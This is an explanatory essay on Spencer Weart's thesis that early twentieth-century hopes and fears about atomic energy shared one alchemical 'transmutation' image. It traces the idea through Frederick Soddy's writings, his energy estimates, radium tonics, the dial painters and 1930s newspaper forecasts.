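# Transmutation imagery and the link between nuclear apocalypse and nuclear paradise

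## What is the claim that atomic doom and atomic paradise were one image?

From 1901 onward, scientists, journalists and novelists made two kinds of prediction about the energy inside atoms. One was atomic paradise, with unlimited power, good health and world peace. The other was atomic doom, the destruction of civilization, humanity or the planet. Often the same person made both. Spencer Weart, an American physicist who became a historian of science, argued in a 1988 book that the two predictions came from one picture, far older than atomic physics, of a hidden power that can completely remake the world, either ruining or perfecting it. This argument is the single-image thesis, and the picture is called the transmutation image, after a word that alchemists and physicists have used for different things.

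### Transmutation in physics and in alchemy

Radioactivity is the radiation that unstable atoms give off. According to Weart's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* (2012), it attracted little notice when Henri Becquerel discovered it in 1896, because the rays from uranium and thorium were so feeble. Marie Curie then discovered radium, whose rays were far stronger, and in 1900 she and her husband Pierre showed vials of glowing radium compounds to a congress of physicists in Paris. Late in 1901, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy, working in Montreal, realised that a pulse of radiation means an atom of one element is turning into an atom of another, with different chemical properties. In physics, transmutation means only this change. During 1902, Rutherford and Soddy, and separately Pierre Curie, showed that radioactivity releases vastly more energy per atom than any other process then known.

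Nobody could yet use this energy. Radioactive elements transmute by themselves, at a fixed rate. H. Stanley Redgrove, revising *Alchemy: Ancient and Modern* in 1922, remarked that scientists had learned a good deal about these spontaneous changes since 1911 but had made almost no progress in turning one element into another at will. In the 1930s Irène Curie and Frédéric Joliot turned aluminium into radioactive phosphorus by bombarding it with particles from radium. But bombs and reactors both depend on fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus such as uranium, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin only at the end of 1938. Some 37 years therefore passed between the discovery of atomic transmutation and any realistic idea of how to release its energy on a large scale, and much of Weart's argument rests on what people wrote during that time.

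Transmutation had a wider meaning in alchemy. Most people associate alchemy with attempts to make gold from lead, but Weart argues in *Images of nuclear energy* (1991), a short statement of his thesis for the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency, that gold was mainly a symbol. Alchemists believed that substances in their crucibles literally died and were reborn, and that matter had to rot before it could become perfect. The philosopher's stone was supposed to bring about this change. It was also thought to act as the elixir of life, which would perfect the body as it perfected metals and perhaps make it immortal. The same sequence stood for a change in a person, who had to pass through spiritual darkness before any great transformation. Weart is interested in this symbolism, but alchemists also did practical work. Principe's *The Secrets of Alchemy* describes how historians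 have come to see them as part of the heritage of chemistry, with useful knowledge of materials and sophisticated theories about matter.

He then extends the idea from the person to society. In many cultures, he writes, the descent into corruption also represents a coming time of plague, war and chaos, at the extreme the destruction of the universe, after which a purified humanity enters a Golden Age (the name, he adds, is no coincidence). This is millenarianism, the religious pattern in which catastrophe clears the way for a perfected age. The encyclopedia entry *New Religious Movements* traces the word to the Book of Revelation and its thousand-year reign of Christ on earth, though scholars now use it for many religions. *Millenarianism in Ancient Judaism*, an entry in the *Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements* (CDAMM), quotes the standard definition, by the historian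 Norman Cohn. He described a salvation that believers will enjoy together, on this earth, soon and suddenly, and which will be total: "no mere improvement on the present but perfection itself". Later scholars loosened the definition. CDAMM's general entry on the subject allows for heavenly as well as earthly salvation, and includes secular movements, such as groups that expect rescue by extraterrestrials. Under this looser definition, a forecast about physics can count as millenarian even if its author has no religion.

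### Weart and the history of images

Weart earned a doctorate in physics and astrophysics in 1968 and worked on solar physics before retraining as a historian at Berkeley. He directed the Center for History of Physics at the American Institute of Physics from 1974 to 2009. His 544-page *Nuclear Fear: A History of Images* was published in 1988. *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* (2012) is a shorter version, rewritten for general readers, that makes much the same overall argument. It adds two more decades of history and newer findings from psychology and neuroscience. The historian Michael Gordin (2012) noted in a review that it drops much of the international material and deals mostly with the United States.

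Weart defines images as "pictures or concepts that carry multiple meanings" in *Questions and answers with Spencer Weart* (Matthews, 2012), and gives as examples the mushroom cloud, Godzilla and the white cooling towers of a reactor. Godzilla stands for the atomic bomb, as everyone recognized at the time, but he also recalls the golem and the mad scientist's monster, and with them the destructive impulses that Weart thinks lurk in everybody.

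The 2012 book opens with a story that Weart assembled from many existing ones. A scientist who has studied alchemy discovers how to release the energy in atoms and has a vision of white towers among gardens. He builds a ray device that cures cancer and sometimes causes it. To protect his country, he makes a robotic creature armed with irresistible weapons. He goes mad when a woman he loves runs from him, and rides the creature to the surface, where the authorities attack, setting off the weapons and poisoning the planet. The woman, who has survived underground, finds him in the wreckage, sane again, and they set out to found a wiser race, perhaps with a white city. Weart picks out four images and gives each an early chapter: the white city, the destroyed planet, the transforming ray and the monstrous creature. He observes that these contradictory ideas fit together oddly well.

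Weart uses the canals of Mars as a model for how such images could get into people's thinking about a new branch of physics. In the late nineteenth century a few astronomers believed they saw thin straight lines on the planet's disk, which looked small and blurred through the telescopes of the time. The French popularizer Camille Flammarion declared in 1892 that the lines were probably canals built by an older race. Percival Lowell of Boston argued that Mars was at a later stage of evolution than Earth and had dried out with age, so astronomers were looking at their own planet's future. He also reasoned that the Martians must have outgrown war, since their canals crossed the whole globe. Most professional astronomers scoffed at these ideas, but much of the public half believed them.

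American Scientist recounts that Eugène Antoniadi's detailed drawings indicated the lines were an optical illusion, and that photographs from the Mount Wilson observatory in California supported him. Undark (2025) adds that the Mount Wilson astronomers used a new reflecting telescope with a 60-inch mirror, and that Flammarion himself came to doubt some of Lowell's ideas. In Weart's view, Flammarion and Lowell had projected an imagined picture of future civilization onto an ambiguous disk. People who look at something unclear tend to perceive what they already had in mind, a mechanism Weart calls central to any history of images.

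In 1901, scientists knew that certain elements glow, give off rays, change into other elements and contain a great deal of energy, but nobody could say what would follow from these facts. The vision of a future perfected by science was then at the height of its popularity. Chicago's 1893 exposition had included a temporary version of it, a "White City" of broad avenues and fountains lit by the new electric lamps. Weart suggests that people read this vision into radioactivity, much as Lowell saw canals on the blurred disk of Mars, and that the word "transmutation" added older and darker associations.

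### Four claims

Weart presents all this as one continuous argument. It contains at least four claims, though, and a reader could accept some of them and reject the others, because they call for different evidence:

1. The images came before the technology.
2. Doom and paradise are two faces of one image.
3. The image descends from alchemy and myth.
4. The image shaped how people judged bombs and reactors.

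Dated texts are enough to check whether the images came first. While studying the nuclear debates of the mid-twentieth century, Weart noticed that cartoonists liked to draw the Earth as a round bomb with a fuse. He had already come across exploding planets in material from the turn of the century, when no one knew of fission. He concluded in the 1991 article that the images "could not have come from any realistic appraisal of nuclear energy". In a later interview, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spencer Weart's Interview* (2018), he dated the ideas of reactors, atomic flying cars and atomic bombs to about 1910, and certainly to 1915 or 1920. He also makes the stronger claim that public views of nuclear energy were just about the same after Hiroshima as before it. Establishing that would take a comparison of what people in general thought before and after 1945, not just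 an early date for the first atomic bomb in fiction.

Weart's central claim is that atomic doom and atomic paradise belong together. He has to show that the two ideas come from a common source, so that evoking one tends to evoke the other, because unrelated ideas can also appear in the same decade. One of his examples is rays, which he argues people had long associated with both life and death. In *My chat (+transcript) with Spencer Weart*, he gave James Pethokoukis hopeful examples, the halos of holy figures and the life-giving sunbeams of Egyptian art, and fearful ones, the evil eye and the harmful influence of stars. He argues that people carried both associations over to radium. Kirkus Reviews' *Nuclear Fear* (1988) quotes the earlier book's phrase for the result, a "bipolar structure of hopeful and fearful images".

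Weart's examples link atomic doom and atomic paradise in two ways. In alchemy and the Book of Revelation, ruin is a stage on the way to perfection, so the metal must rot and the old world must burn. In the most common image of the years after 1945, humanity stood at a crossroads between atomic destruction and an atomic Golden Age, and could reach the Golden Age without going through the destruction. Weart counts both as the same double-faced image because the power is the same and the outcome is total in each. In his chronology, hope and fear fell out of balance from the later 1950s on, as distrust of everything nuclear took over.

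The claim of descent is that the atomic image came from older ones. Weart calls transmutation a "doorway" through which archaic images entered stories about nuclear energy. According to the philosopher Robert Crease's summary in *Nuclear fear revisited* (2010), Weart found that fearful plots about arrogant scientists who probe nature's secrets with special machines and release powers they cannot control closely resemble older plots about magicians and alchemists. Weart also identifies roots in Christianity and literature, which the Argentine historian Boris Matías Grinchpun (2015) lists in a review of *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*. They range from the apocalypse to the golem, Frankenstein's monster and the robots of the play *R.U.R.* Weart considers it relatively new that, in the atomic versions, a small group or even one careless experimenter could end the world. In earlier versions, the end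 was an act of God or a cosmic accident.

"Descends from" can also mean two things. It may mean that the images were passed down historically, as when Soddy, who had read up on the history of alchemy, deliberately brought its myths into his popular writing. Or it may mean that the human mind produces such images repeatedly, whether or not people have read about alchemy. Weart writes of "ancient archetypal images", and Gordin mentions a possible link to the collective unconscious, the psychologist Carl Jung's name for a store of symbols that all people share. Historians can document the first kind of descent from libraries and letters, but the second needs support from psychology.

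Weart's largest claim, which Grinchpun reports as the central argument of the 2012 preface, is that images buried in people's minds have affected history more than scholars usually suppose. Gail Russell's *Images that shape the nuclear debate* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1988) collects the main cases from the 1988 book. People trusted in healing rays before there was good evidence that the rays helped. Scientists, journalists and officials promised wonders from civilian reactors well before ordinary business practice would have justified building them. By the 1960s the fearful images had become stronger than the hopeful ones and turned much of the public against peaceful uses too. Weart even traces President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space to death-ray stories. The 1991 article adds a smaller example from Taiwan, where the atomic energy authorities ran an expensive campaign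 in 1989 to win support for a new reactor. Surveys showed that if the campaign had any effect, it made people more worried. Weart attributes this to the way any reminder of nuclear power, even a soothing one, brings up all of people's associations with it. He told Matthews that nuclear fear concerns him chiefly because it holds back reactors, which he thinks the world desperately needs as a relatively carbon-free source of energy.

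### Four levels of explanation

Weart does not think that old myths explain everything about the public's response to nuclear energy. At the end of the 1991 article he asks what gave it such power as a symbol, and answers on four levels:

1. **Technical facts.** Reactors really are an extraordinarily concentrated source of power, and radiation really can cause mutations.
2. **Social and political meaning.** Reactors came to stand for modern industrial society and for the authorities that run it, and people chose which technical facts to stress accordingly.
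3. **Old myths.** Stories of divine secrets, mad scientists, dreadful pollution and cosmic apocalypse gathered around nuclear energy from its birth, far more than around any other technology.
4. **Fear of nuclear war.** This supplies a deep anxiety beneath the rest, which people never quite forget.

Each further level of Weart's explanation addresses a question the previous one leaves open. Many industries are dangerous, so the technical facts alone don't explain why people dwelt on these particular dangers, and Weart turns to politics. But many industries are also large, secretive and close to government. He attributes the choice of reactors as the symbol of them all "largely" to the myths, and the single-image thesis is part of that last explanation.

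Not all four levels apply to every period. Before 1945 no one lived under the threat of nuclear war, and before the 1940s there were no reactors to resent. In the first decades of the century, only a few facts about radium, people's existing feelings about science and industry, and the myths were available.

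## How did the first radioactivity researchers come to promise Eden and warn of ruin?

By the autumn of 1901, Ernest Rutherford had spent two years puzzling over what he called an "emanation" that thorium, a weakly radioactive metal, constantly gives off. He suspected it was a gas, but he was a physicist and needed a chemist to make sure. Frederick Soddy, 24, had come to McGill University in Montreal the year before as a chemistry demonstrator. Richard Sclove (1989), in *From Alchemy to Atomic War*, reconstructs their work together, which began in October. A brief experiment convinced them both that the emanation was probably a gas. Soddy then found that it would not react with powerful chemical reagents, which suggested it was one of the inert gases, a family that chemists had discovered only between 1894 and 1898. He concluded that the thorium must be turning into a different element.

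The details later needed correcting. Soddy's *The Interpretation of Radium and the Structure of the Atom* (1920), the fourth edition of his best-known book, lists four products between thorium and the gas, and gives an atom of the gas an average life of 76 seconds. But the conclusion that one element was changing into another proved correct.

Soddy later remembered calling out to Rutherford that this was transmutation. Rutherford, he said, begged him not to use the word because people would have their heads off as alchemists. The story was first printed more than fifty years afterwards, so the wording may not be exact, but the worry is believable. Even in June 1905, Curie's Nobel lecture, *Radioactive substances, especially radium*, described their work as a true theory of transmutation and immediately added, "although not as the alchemists understood it".

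### Which came first, the alchemy or the discovery?

Soddy had not always thought well of alchemists. In lectures on the history of chemistry at McGill in the autumn of 1900, he dismissed the whole alchemical period as the result of "a mental aberration". Chemists then defined the atom as something nobody could change or divide, and by that definition the alchemists had wasted their time.

During the same academic year, Soddy got to know the McGill physicists and heard about two ideas that conflicted with this definition. J. J. Thomson, who had identified the electron in 1897, proposed that atoms might have electrical parts. The astrophysicist Norman Lockyer argued from the spectra of starlight that heavy and light elements were evolving from one another inside stars. Soddy went back to the history and wrote a short, unpublished paper, "Alchemy and Chemistry". He defended some alchemists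 as honest investigators, counted the great chemist Robert Boyle among them, and declared that transmutation was the one ultimate goal of chemistry.

Earlier historians assumed that Soddy wrote this paper after the thorium experiments. Sclove thinks the evidence, though "not conclusive", strongly suggests that he wrote it weeks or months before them. If so, Soddy was already hoping for transmutation when he began the experiments, which helps explain how he recognised it so quickly. The paper presents transmutation as a distant goal, which would be slightly odd just after watching it happen, but Soddy could still have written it then. He had only seen thorium change by itself, and he went on treating transmutation on demand as a goal for years afterwards.

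The dating affects how much Weart can claim. If Sclove is right, alchemy influenced the science of radioactivity as well as the stories people told about it. If the older view is right, Soddy took up alchemy to describe a result he already had. In either case, he returned to the alchemists because of modern physics, and found something to admire in their books only after Thomson and Lockyer had made him take transmutation seriously.

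Frederick Soddy recalled that when he made the connection, he felt an exaltation greater than joy, as well as pride at having been "chosen from all chemists of all ages to discover natural transmutation".

### The first warnings

According to Sclove, Soddy wanted to advance pure knowledge and only gradually thought about the practical consequences of his work. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde measured the heat that radium gives off. By that spring Rutherford and Soddy had concluded that this energy came from inside the atom, and that non-radioactive elements probably contained comparable amounts. Soddy's first popular article on the uses of radium, in July 1903, was mostly about medicine and industry, and mentioned artificial transmutation only in its last paragraph.

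The idea that all matter might contain this energy was more alarming than anything about radium itself, which was extremely scarce. Soddy told the Corps of Royal Engineers in a 1904 lecture on radium that whoever learned to control the release of atomic energy would have a weapon that could destroy the earth. He then reassured them, though the remark sounds like a warning when quoted alone. He reasoned that no such release can have happened in the earth's long past, because the earth still exists, and he took this as the best evidence that none ever would.

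Rutherford treated the same possibility as a joke. He liked to say that some fool in a laboratory might blow up the universe unawares. He also suggested playfully to the physicist William Dampier Whetham that, with the right detonator, a wave of atomic disintegration might spread through all matter. Both men had in mind one malicious or careless person blowing up the planet, and were not yet worried about a bomb in a war.

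Pierre Curie's more famous warning, in his Nobel lecture, concerned the harm radium can do to the body. Someone who carries a few centigrams of a radium salt in a pocket for a few hours feels nothing, he explained, but after fifteen days the skin reddens and then opens into a sore that is very hard to heal. Longer exposure could lead to paralysis and death. Immediately afterwards, he said that radium could become very dangerous in criminal hands, and asked whether mankind was ready to profit from knowing nature's secrets. He compared the new discoveries with Alfred Nobel's explosives, which had allowed people to do wonderful work but had also served "great criminals who are leading the peoples towards war". Like Nobel, he expected more good than harm.

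So the danger Curie described was radiation injury. He had mentioned the large amount of energy in radium much earlier in the lecture, but did not connect it with weapons. Others were already imagining radiation injury on a larger scale. *Fifty Years Before the Atom Bomb* reproduces a London newspaper item of January 1904 in which a "Mons. Danyaz" says that a kilogram of radium could kill the population of Paris if they all came within its influence. They would feel nothing at first, then die weeks later. The comparison with explosives makes Curie's lecture a clear early case of one discovery promising both benefit and harm, though he could make that point from the example of dynamite, without drawing on alchemy.

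### How much energy was there?

Soddy liked to hold up a bottle containing about a pound of uranium oxide, worth about £1. In *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), based on popular lectures he gave at the University of Glasgow in 1908, he asked readers to marvel that the bottle held the energy of about nine hundred tons of coal. By 1915 he was equating a pound of radioactive material with 150 tons of coal, and in the 1920 edition of the book the bottle held the energy of "at least one hundred and sixty tons" of coal.

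The later figure is easy to reconstruct. Curie put the heat from radium at about 100 calories per gram per hour, or 876,000 calories per gram per year. The output falls as the radium decays, but for this kind of decay the total heat equals the starting rate multiplied by the average life of an atom, which Soddy gave as 2,500 years.

876,000 × 2,500 ≈ 2.2 billion calories per gram

Burning a gram of good coal yields roughly 7,000 calories, and a gram of radium releases about 300,000 times as much energy. This ratio is close to the "third of a million" that Soddy used in his later essays but far below the two million he printed in 1909, even though he was already using the same average life for radium.

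Modern atomic masses give an independent check. Each atom of radium-226 eventually becomes lead-206, and throws out five helium nuclei on the way. The products weigh slightly less than the original atom:

226.0254 − 205.9745 − (5 × 4.0026) = 0.0379 atomic mass units

By Einstein's E = mc², the missing mass corresponds to about 35 million electronvolts (MeV) per atom. Fission of a uranium-235 nucleus releases about 200 MeV. The table converts these energies into equivalent amounts of coal, using British tons of 2,240 pounds and 30 megajoules per kilogram.

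| Source of the energy | Times the energy of the same weight of coal | Tons of coal per pound |
|---|---|---|
| Radium, Soddy in 1909 | 2,000,000 | 900 |
| Radioactive material, Soddy in 1915 | 340,000 | 150 |
| Radium, Soddy in 1920 | 360,000 | 160 |
| Radium decaying to lead, modern value | 500,000 | 220 |
| Uranium-238 decaying to lead, modern value | 700,000 | 310 |
| Uranium-235 undergoing fission, modern value | 2,700,000 | 1,200 |

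Soddy's 150 tons was therefore too low by about a third for radium and about half for uranium, a good result for 1915. His 1909 overestimate happens to be close to the value for fission, which nobody had yet imagined.

The main difficulty was how slowly radium releases its energy, not how much it holds. At Curie's rate, a pound gives off about 50 watts, as much as a dim light bulb uses, and uranium is millions of times slower. If the pound of radium released all its energy over one year, it would supply about 200 kilowatts, enough to run a small factory. If it did so in a thousandth of a second, it would explode like about 1,600 tons of TNT. The total energy is the same in each case, and the rate determines whether the pound is a fuel or an explosive. Anyone who believed that people would learn to control the rate therefore had reason to expect both.

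*The Power of the Atom*, a 1923 newspaper report, claimed in a single sentence that the energy wasted in radioactivity would be enough, if anyone could harness it, to destroy the world or even to achieve eternal peace. Rutherford, whom the reporter was interviewing, doubted that anyone could control the atom to that extent. He was right about radioactive decay, which engineers still cannot speed up to produce power. Fission avoids this problem because a neutron splits a nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split further nuclei. The rate of fission can therefore stay steady, as in a reactor, or multiply, as in a bomb.

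This arithmetic counts against one part of Weart's case. He wrote that the early images could not have come from any realistic appraisal of nuclear energy, but Soddy's appraisal of the amount was realistic, though he had no idea how to release it. The pairing of promise and threat also has a simple explanation that doesn't depend on myth, because a very concentrated store of energy is useful if it comes out slowly and deadly if it comes out fast.

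Too little uranium was being mined to transform the planet. Soddy believed that the mines of Cornwall had produced over ten tons in the previous year. At his corrected rate, that would replace about four million tons of coal, when Britain was mining roughly 260 million tons a year. This would have been a valuable new industry, but to promise a new world, Soddy also had to assume that all elements contain such energy and that people would one day be able to release it. The largest hopes and fears both depended on that assumption, because ordinary rock could then be a fuel that ended all scarcity or an explosive that might destroy the earth in one experiment. Nobody had measured such energy in ordinary rock, and the assumption was wrong for most common elements, which would absorb energy when broken apart.

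Soddy's revisions suggest that his vision did not depend much on the figures. Between 1909 and 1920 he cut his estimate of the energy in the bottle by more than four fifths, but he did not change the next two claims, that a ton of uranium could light London for a year and that the energy in uranium would be worth a thousand times as much as the metal.

### The Garden of Eden and the lost race

The best-known sentence in Soddy's *The Interpretation of Radium*, about turning the world into a garden, comes from a passage about the distant past. The Environment & Society Portal instead quotes it as a prediction that atomic energy would let people reclaim the deserts and "make the whole world one smiling Garden of Eden".

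Soddy had just explained that radioactivity made the earth much older than physicists used to allow. He wondered whether humans had been there for more of that time than anyone supposed, and called it "interesting and harmless to indulge in a little speculation". Some old legends, he noted, fit the new physics curiously well. The Ouroboros, the serpent that eats its own tail, seemed to him a good symbol for a universe where matter breaks down in one place and builds up again in another. The philosopher's stone was said both to transmute metals and to act as the elixir of life. Soddy thought this apparently meaningless combination was almost literally correct, because energy is the life of the physical universe and transmutation is the key to it. He preferred to believe that the legend was an echo of an earlier civilisation that had mastered the atom and then vanished so completely that even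 its atoms had time to disintegrate.

Frederick Soddy imagined an ancient, vanished race that had learned to transmute matter and made the world a Garden of Eden. Such a race, he reasoned, would hardly need to work for its bread, and could water the deserts, thaw the poles and perhaps emigrate to other planets. In the same paragraph, he explained how it might have lost everything. "By a single mistake" it could have reversed the positions of man and nature, leaving the whole world to start its long climb again. He suggested that the biblical Fall of Man might be the memory of such a disaster.

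Sclove notes that Soddy was looking backwards here as much as forwards, and placed the garden firmly in the future only later. Earlier in the same article, though, Sclove too introduces the sentence as part of Soddy's vision of an atomic-powered humanity. The forward-looking reading has some basis, since Soddy had written some pages earlier that people would surely learn to transmute elements one day, and had compared his own generation to savages who had seen natural fires but could not yet light one. Still, the shortened quotation turns a conditional statement about an imaginary race into a forecast, and leaves out the catastrophe.

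The full paragraph is better evidence for Weart's thesis than the shortened version, and it is an unusually clear example of transmutation imagery in a leading scientist's work. In it, Soddy attributes both paradise and ruin to one power and explains both by transmutation, drawing on the philosopher's stone and Genesis.

Soddy's story reverses the order of the alchemical and millenarian stories that Weart describes, in which ruin comes before paradise. Soddy's race reaches its garden and then loses it. The disaster purifies nobody, and the survivors have to begin again. If this is the transmutation image, the image allows paradise and ruin in either order, which makes the single-image thesis harder to test.

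In 1909, Soddy placed ruin in the past. The closing pages of the book, which are about the future, contain no disaster. He describes all of history as a struggle for energy and says that, with radium, only knowledge limits the supply. Earlier physics had predicted a slowly dying world in which every achievement would eventually come to nothing. Now people could hope to control the "primary fountains of energy", although he thought this was still far off.

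Soddy also had practical reasons for making the promise. Britons had worried about running out of coal since at least 1865, when the economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question*. Soddy's father-in-law, George Beilby, was an industrial chemist who campaigned for more efficient use of fuel, and by 1906 Soddy was telling other scientists that power would be the most important application of atomic science. Concern about coal alone could have led him to much of the atomic paradise he promised.

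In the 1920 edition Soddy kept the lost race but removed the "single mistake", so the world now falls back under nature's control "for some unknown reason". He also added a catastrophe in which people play no part. The geologist John Joly had calculated that if rocks throughout the globe contained even two parts of radium in a million million, the centre of the earth would grow 1,800 °C hotter in a hundred million years, because the heat could hardly escape through the crust. Eventually the crust would give way and the planet would become a ball of glowing gas, then cool, form a new crust and start again. Soddy remarked that this was very much the fate foretold in the Bible. But on the evidence of earthquake waves he thought it more probable that the radioactive material lay only in the crust, in which case the earth could stay as it was for hundreds of millions of years.

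### Aberdeen, November 1915

Soddy moved to the University of Aberdeen as a professor shortly before the First World War. On 17 November 1915 he gave a talk to the local branch of the Independent Labour Party titled "Physical Force: Man's Servant or His Master?" The talk appears in his *Science and Life* (1920), a collection from his Aberdeen years.

Much of it repeats the hopeful account of 1909. He explains that coal and food are stored sunlight, and that the most common materials contain far more energy than anyone can yet use. He then asks his audience to suppose that someone has learned to release this energy as quickly as they please. A pound of material would yield as much energy as 150 tons of coal. "How splendid!" he says. But it could also do the work of 150 tons of dynamite, and he asks them to imagine such an explosive being used in the war then under way.

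He understated the comparison with dynamite. Coal releases about six times as much energy as dynamite for its weight, because it burns with oxygen from the air while dynamite has to carry its own. By his own figures, the pound held as much energy as around 900 tons of dynamite.

Soddy thought an immediate discovery unlikely but possible, perhaps in time for the next generation to use it, and was fairly certain that it would come eventually. He hoped it would not come until people understood what it involved. He had earlier described to the Royal Engineers a weapon controlled by a single man with his hand on a lever, and had trusted nature to keep it out of that man's hands. By 1915 the danger was that governments at war would use a stronger explosive to do what they were already doing. He also rejected the comforting idea that terrible weapons would end war. Science had not made war impossible,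 as some people had expected, so he saw no reason to think that any later invention would do so by itself.

He told the Workers' Educational Association in Aberdeen much the same that year. In a passage Sclove quotes, he said that no one could pretend that control of atomic energy would be a blessing at the present stage of human development. He added that the effects of physical science on society were likely to be "annihilating" unless moral progress caught up.

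Even so, in the opening essay of *Science and Life*, which he revised for publication just after the war, he still forecast that a world with almost unlimited energy would be "a veritable Garden of Eden". This time he plainly placed Eden in the future. He also asked whether mankind was ready for such an increase in its powers, given that it had used the last one to produce "more millionaires and more slums". His doubts had grown, and he now made the promise depend on political reform, but he still expected the same energy to make either paradise or ruin possible.

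Sclove explains the change largely through politics. Soddy first heard serious political discussion at Beilby's house in Glasgow, and it led him to support women's suffrage and Irish home rule. Glasgow was also a centre of labour unrest. In a 1913 newspaper article, Soddy already combined the old utopian language with a new unease. He then read and praised *The World Set Free*, the atomic-war novel that Wells dedicated to *The Interpretation of Radium*. Sclove thinks the novel gave him a concrete picture of how atomic bombs would be used.

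The war itself influenced Soddy most. He worked day and night on war research and enjoyed the technical problems, but came to feel that it was futile. He saw chemists developing poison gas. He was especially shocked that the industrial process for taking nitrogen from the air, which had been used to make fertiliser, was now used to make explosives on an enormous scale. Even radium was used in the war, in luminous paint for military instruments.

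This account seems convincing, although it is hard to say how much weight each influence deserves, and Sclove himself allows that Soddy may have begun to worry before he read Wells. The physics can't explain the change, because Soddy's estimate of the energy had fallen sharply since 1909 and he was no closer to knowing how to release it. In 1900 a professor of history had told him flatly that there would never be another war. Soddy had always had both outcomes in mind, but the war led him to put the bad one first.

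## How far had the image spread before the atomic bomb?

Few people heard Soddy speak in Aberdeen. Between 1903 and 1940, most of the public learned about atoms, and mainly about radium, from newspapers, medicine bottles and films. For a master's thesis on early press coverage of atomic science, Larson (1992) randomly sampled 125 of the 763 items on radioactivity and X-rays in The New York Times's index for 1896 to 1922. Of these, 36 per cent dealt only with medicine, while seven items discussed radium or X-rays as a source of power and five discussed military uses. A sample of 130 items from The Times of London contained two on power and seven on military uses. Forecasts about atomic energy were therefore a small part of the coverage in these two papers.

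Larson also scored the tone of the New York items and found 50 positive, 64 neutral and 11 negative. An item counted as neutral if it expressed no view or balanced good opinions against bad ones, so an article that promised paradise and warned of ruin in equal measure would have been scored neutral. The figures show that mainly fearful articles were rare, but not how often hope and fear appeared together, which is what Weart's thesis is about.

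### Elixir and poison

Radium's medical reputation was partly deserved. *Radiation Evangelists* (2020), a history of early radiation therapy, points out that X-rays and radium visibly shrank tumours long before anyone understood why, so early treatment relied on "a kind of faith". Physicians gradually narrowed their use of radium to cancer, according to *Substance of the sun*, a dissertation on American radium medicines. Newspapers were less careful, and Weart found reports that radium might cure tuberculosis, make the blind see, create life and raise the dead.

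The idea of creating life came from a laboratory, where John Burke, a Cambridge physicist, put radium in sterile broth and believed that the specks he saw were a primitive form of life, which he called "radiobes". According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, A. Douglas Rudge repeated the experiments and concluded that the specks were sulphate precipitates. By 1906, when Burke published a book about radiobes, few scientists took him seriously.

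By 1930, there were about 100 patent medicines with radium as the active ingredient, according to Weart. These pastes, tonics, powders, pills and suppositories were sold as cures for everything from warts to baldness and as a way to restore youth and sexual vigour. According to *Substance of the sun*, hundreds of thousands of Americans bought them in the 1920s. The best-known product was Radithor, a bottled water containing radium. Its maker, William Bailey, sold some 400,000 bottles at a dollar each, according to one count reported in Popular Science's *The radioactive ‘miracle water’ that killed its believers*.

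These tonics were a commercial version of the elixir of life, which Soddy had linked to transmutation. The elixir was supposed to rid the body of illness and old age, much as atomic paradise would rid the world of toil and scarcity, and both relied on a single hidden power. The tonics are good evidence that people outside laboratories connected radium with total renewal. But buying Radithor for a dollar involved none of the ordeal that alchemists expected before perfection.

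People also had reasons to buy radium that had little to do with alchemy. A historian told Popular Science that radium became mainstream "because the radium industry wanted this to happen". The two faces in Lavine's *The two faces of radium in early American nuclear culture* (2014) are radium as a refined element and radium as a mineral, rather than hope and fear. In Lavine's account, the refined element caught the public's attention as part of a story of modern super-science, and the mineral kept that attention because it seemed available and practical.

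The harm from radium became public in the 1920s. In 1917 the United States Radium Company patented a luminous paint called Undark, which young women at its factory in East Orange, New Jersey, applied to watch and clock dials. They were mostly Italian immigrants, according to the New-York Historical Society's *Get Me a Radium Highball*, and they used their lips to bring their brushes to a fine point. Some also painted their lips and teeth to surprise their husbands and boyfriends. By 1922 many had mouth sores and decaying teeth. Radium behaves chemically like calcium, so the body stores it in bone, where it keeps irradiating the surrounding tissue. Infections and cancers of the jaw followed. The company argued that such tiny amounts of radium, if they had any effect, would be beneficial, as the makers of radium tonics also claimed. It settled with a group of the women in 1928.

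The second scandal involved Eben Byers, a rich Pittsburgh businessman. After he broke his arm in 1927, a physician recommended Radithor. Byers drank an estimated 2,800 ounces or more over the next five years and died in March 1932. Carter (2018), in *Radioactive Cure-alls*, credits the case with helping to bring in modern regulation of radioactive materials.

The dial painters' story seems to have changed radiation's image more slowly than the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suggests when it describes a change "from panacea to poison". The New York Times reported on the dial painters' cancers in 1925, but a physician still recommended a radium drink to Byers two years later. Hospitals went on using radium against cancer after his death, while the tonics disappeared, mostly in the late 1930s when the law became stricter. Weart notes that newspapers correctly reported that radiation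 could cause sterility, mutations and cancer, but readers knew common chemicals could do the same, and trusted competent doctors to do more good than harm.

When radium killed people, Americans mostly treated it as a dangerous product, to be handled with lawsuits and regulations, rather than as a sign of the end of the world. This is a problem for the single-image thesis if reminding people of one side of the image should bring the other to mind. The medical facts also explain radium's double reputation without reference to myth. Its rays kill living cells. A doctor who aims them briefly at a tumour may save the patient, but radium that stays in the jaw for years may cause a tumour.

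### Promises and rebuttals in the newspapers

Forecasts about energy came largely from a new kind of specialist reporter. Waldemar Kaempffert had been writing about radium and similar subjects for a quarter of a century when he became science editor of The New York Times in 1927. In 1934 he predicted that one building "no larger than a small-town post office" would probably hold all the equipment needed to supply the United States with atomic energy. He thought the new industry might produce gold as a waste product, which people could use for roofing.

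Weart gives several reasons why such journalists shared the scientists' hopes. Radium stories sold papers. The reporters had scientific training, spent many hours with leading researchers, admired them and depended on them for information. They had usually chosen the job because they thought science was a force for progress. They also wanted the public to support science, which would keep science journalism going.

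These reasons explain Kaempffert's general enthusiasm better than they explain this forecast, because Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the day, had just publicly rejected the idea. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace the argument through the press. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and one British newspaper foresaw "the complete abolition of irksome manual labour". Rutherford knew that the process used far more energy than it released. Each split nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit its target. With protons of a million electronvolts each, the experimenters put in roughly six million times as much energy as they got out. In September 1933 Rutherford called talk of using atomic energy with existing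 means and knowledge "moonshine", and the New York Herald Tribune ran the headline "Atom-Powered World Absurd, Scientists Told". Scientists disagreed on the question, and Kaempffert sided with the hopeful ones when he made his forecast the following year.

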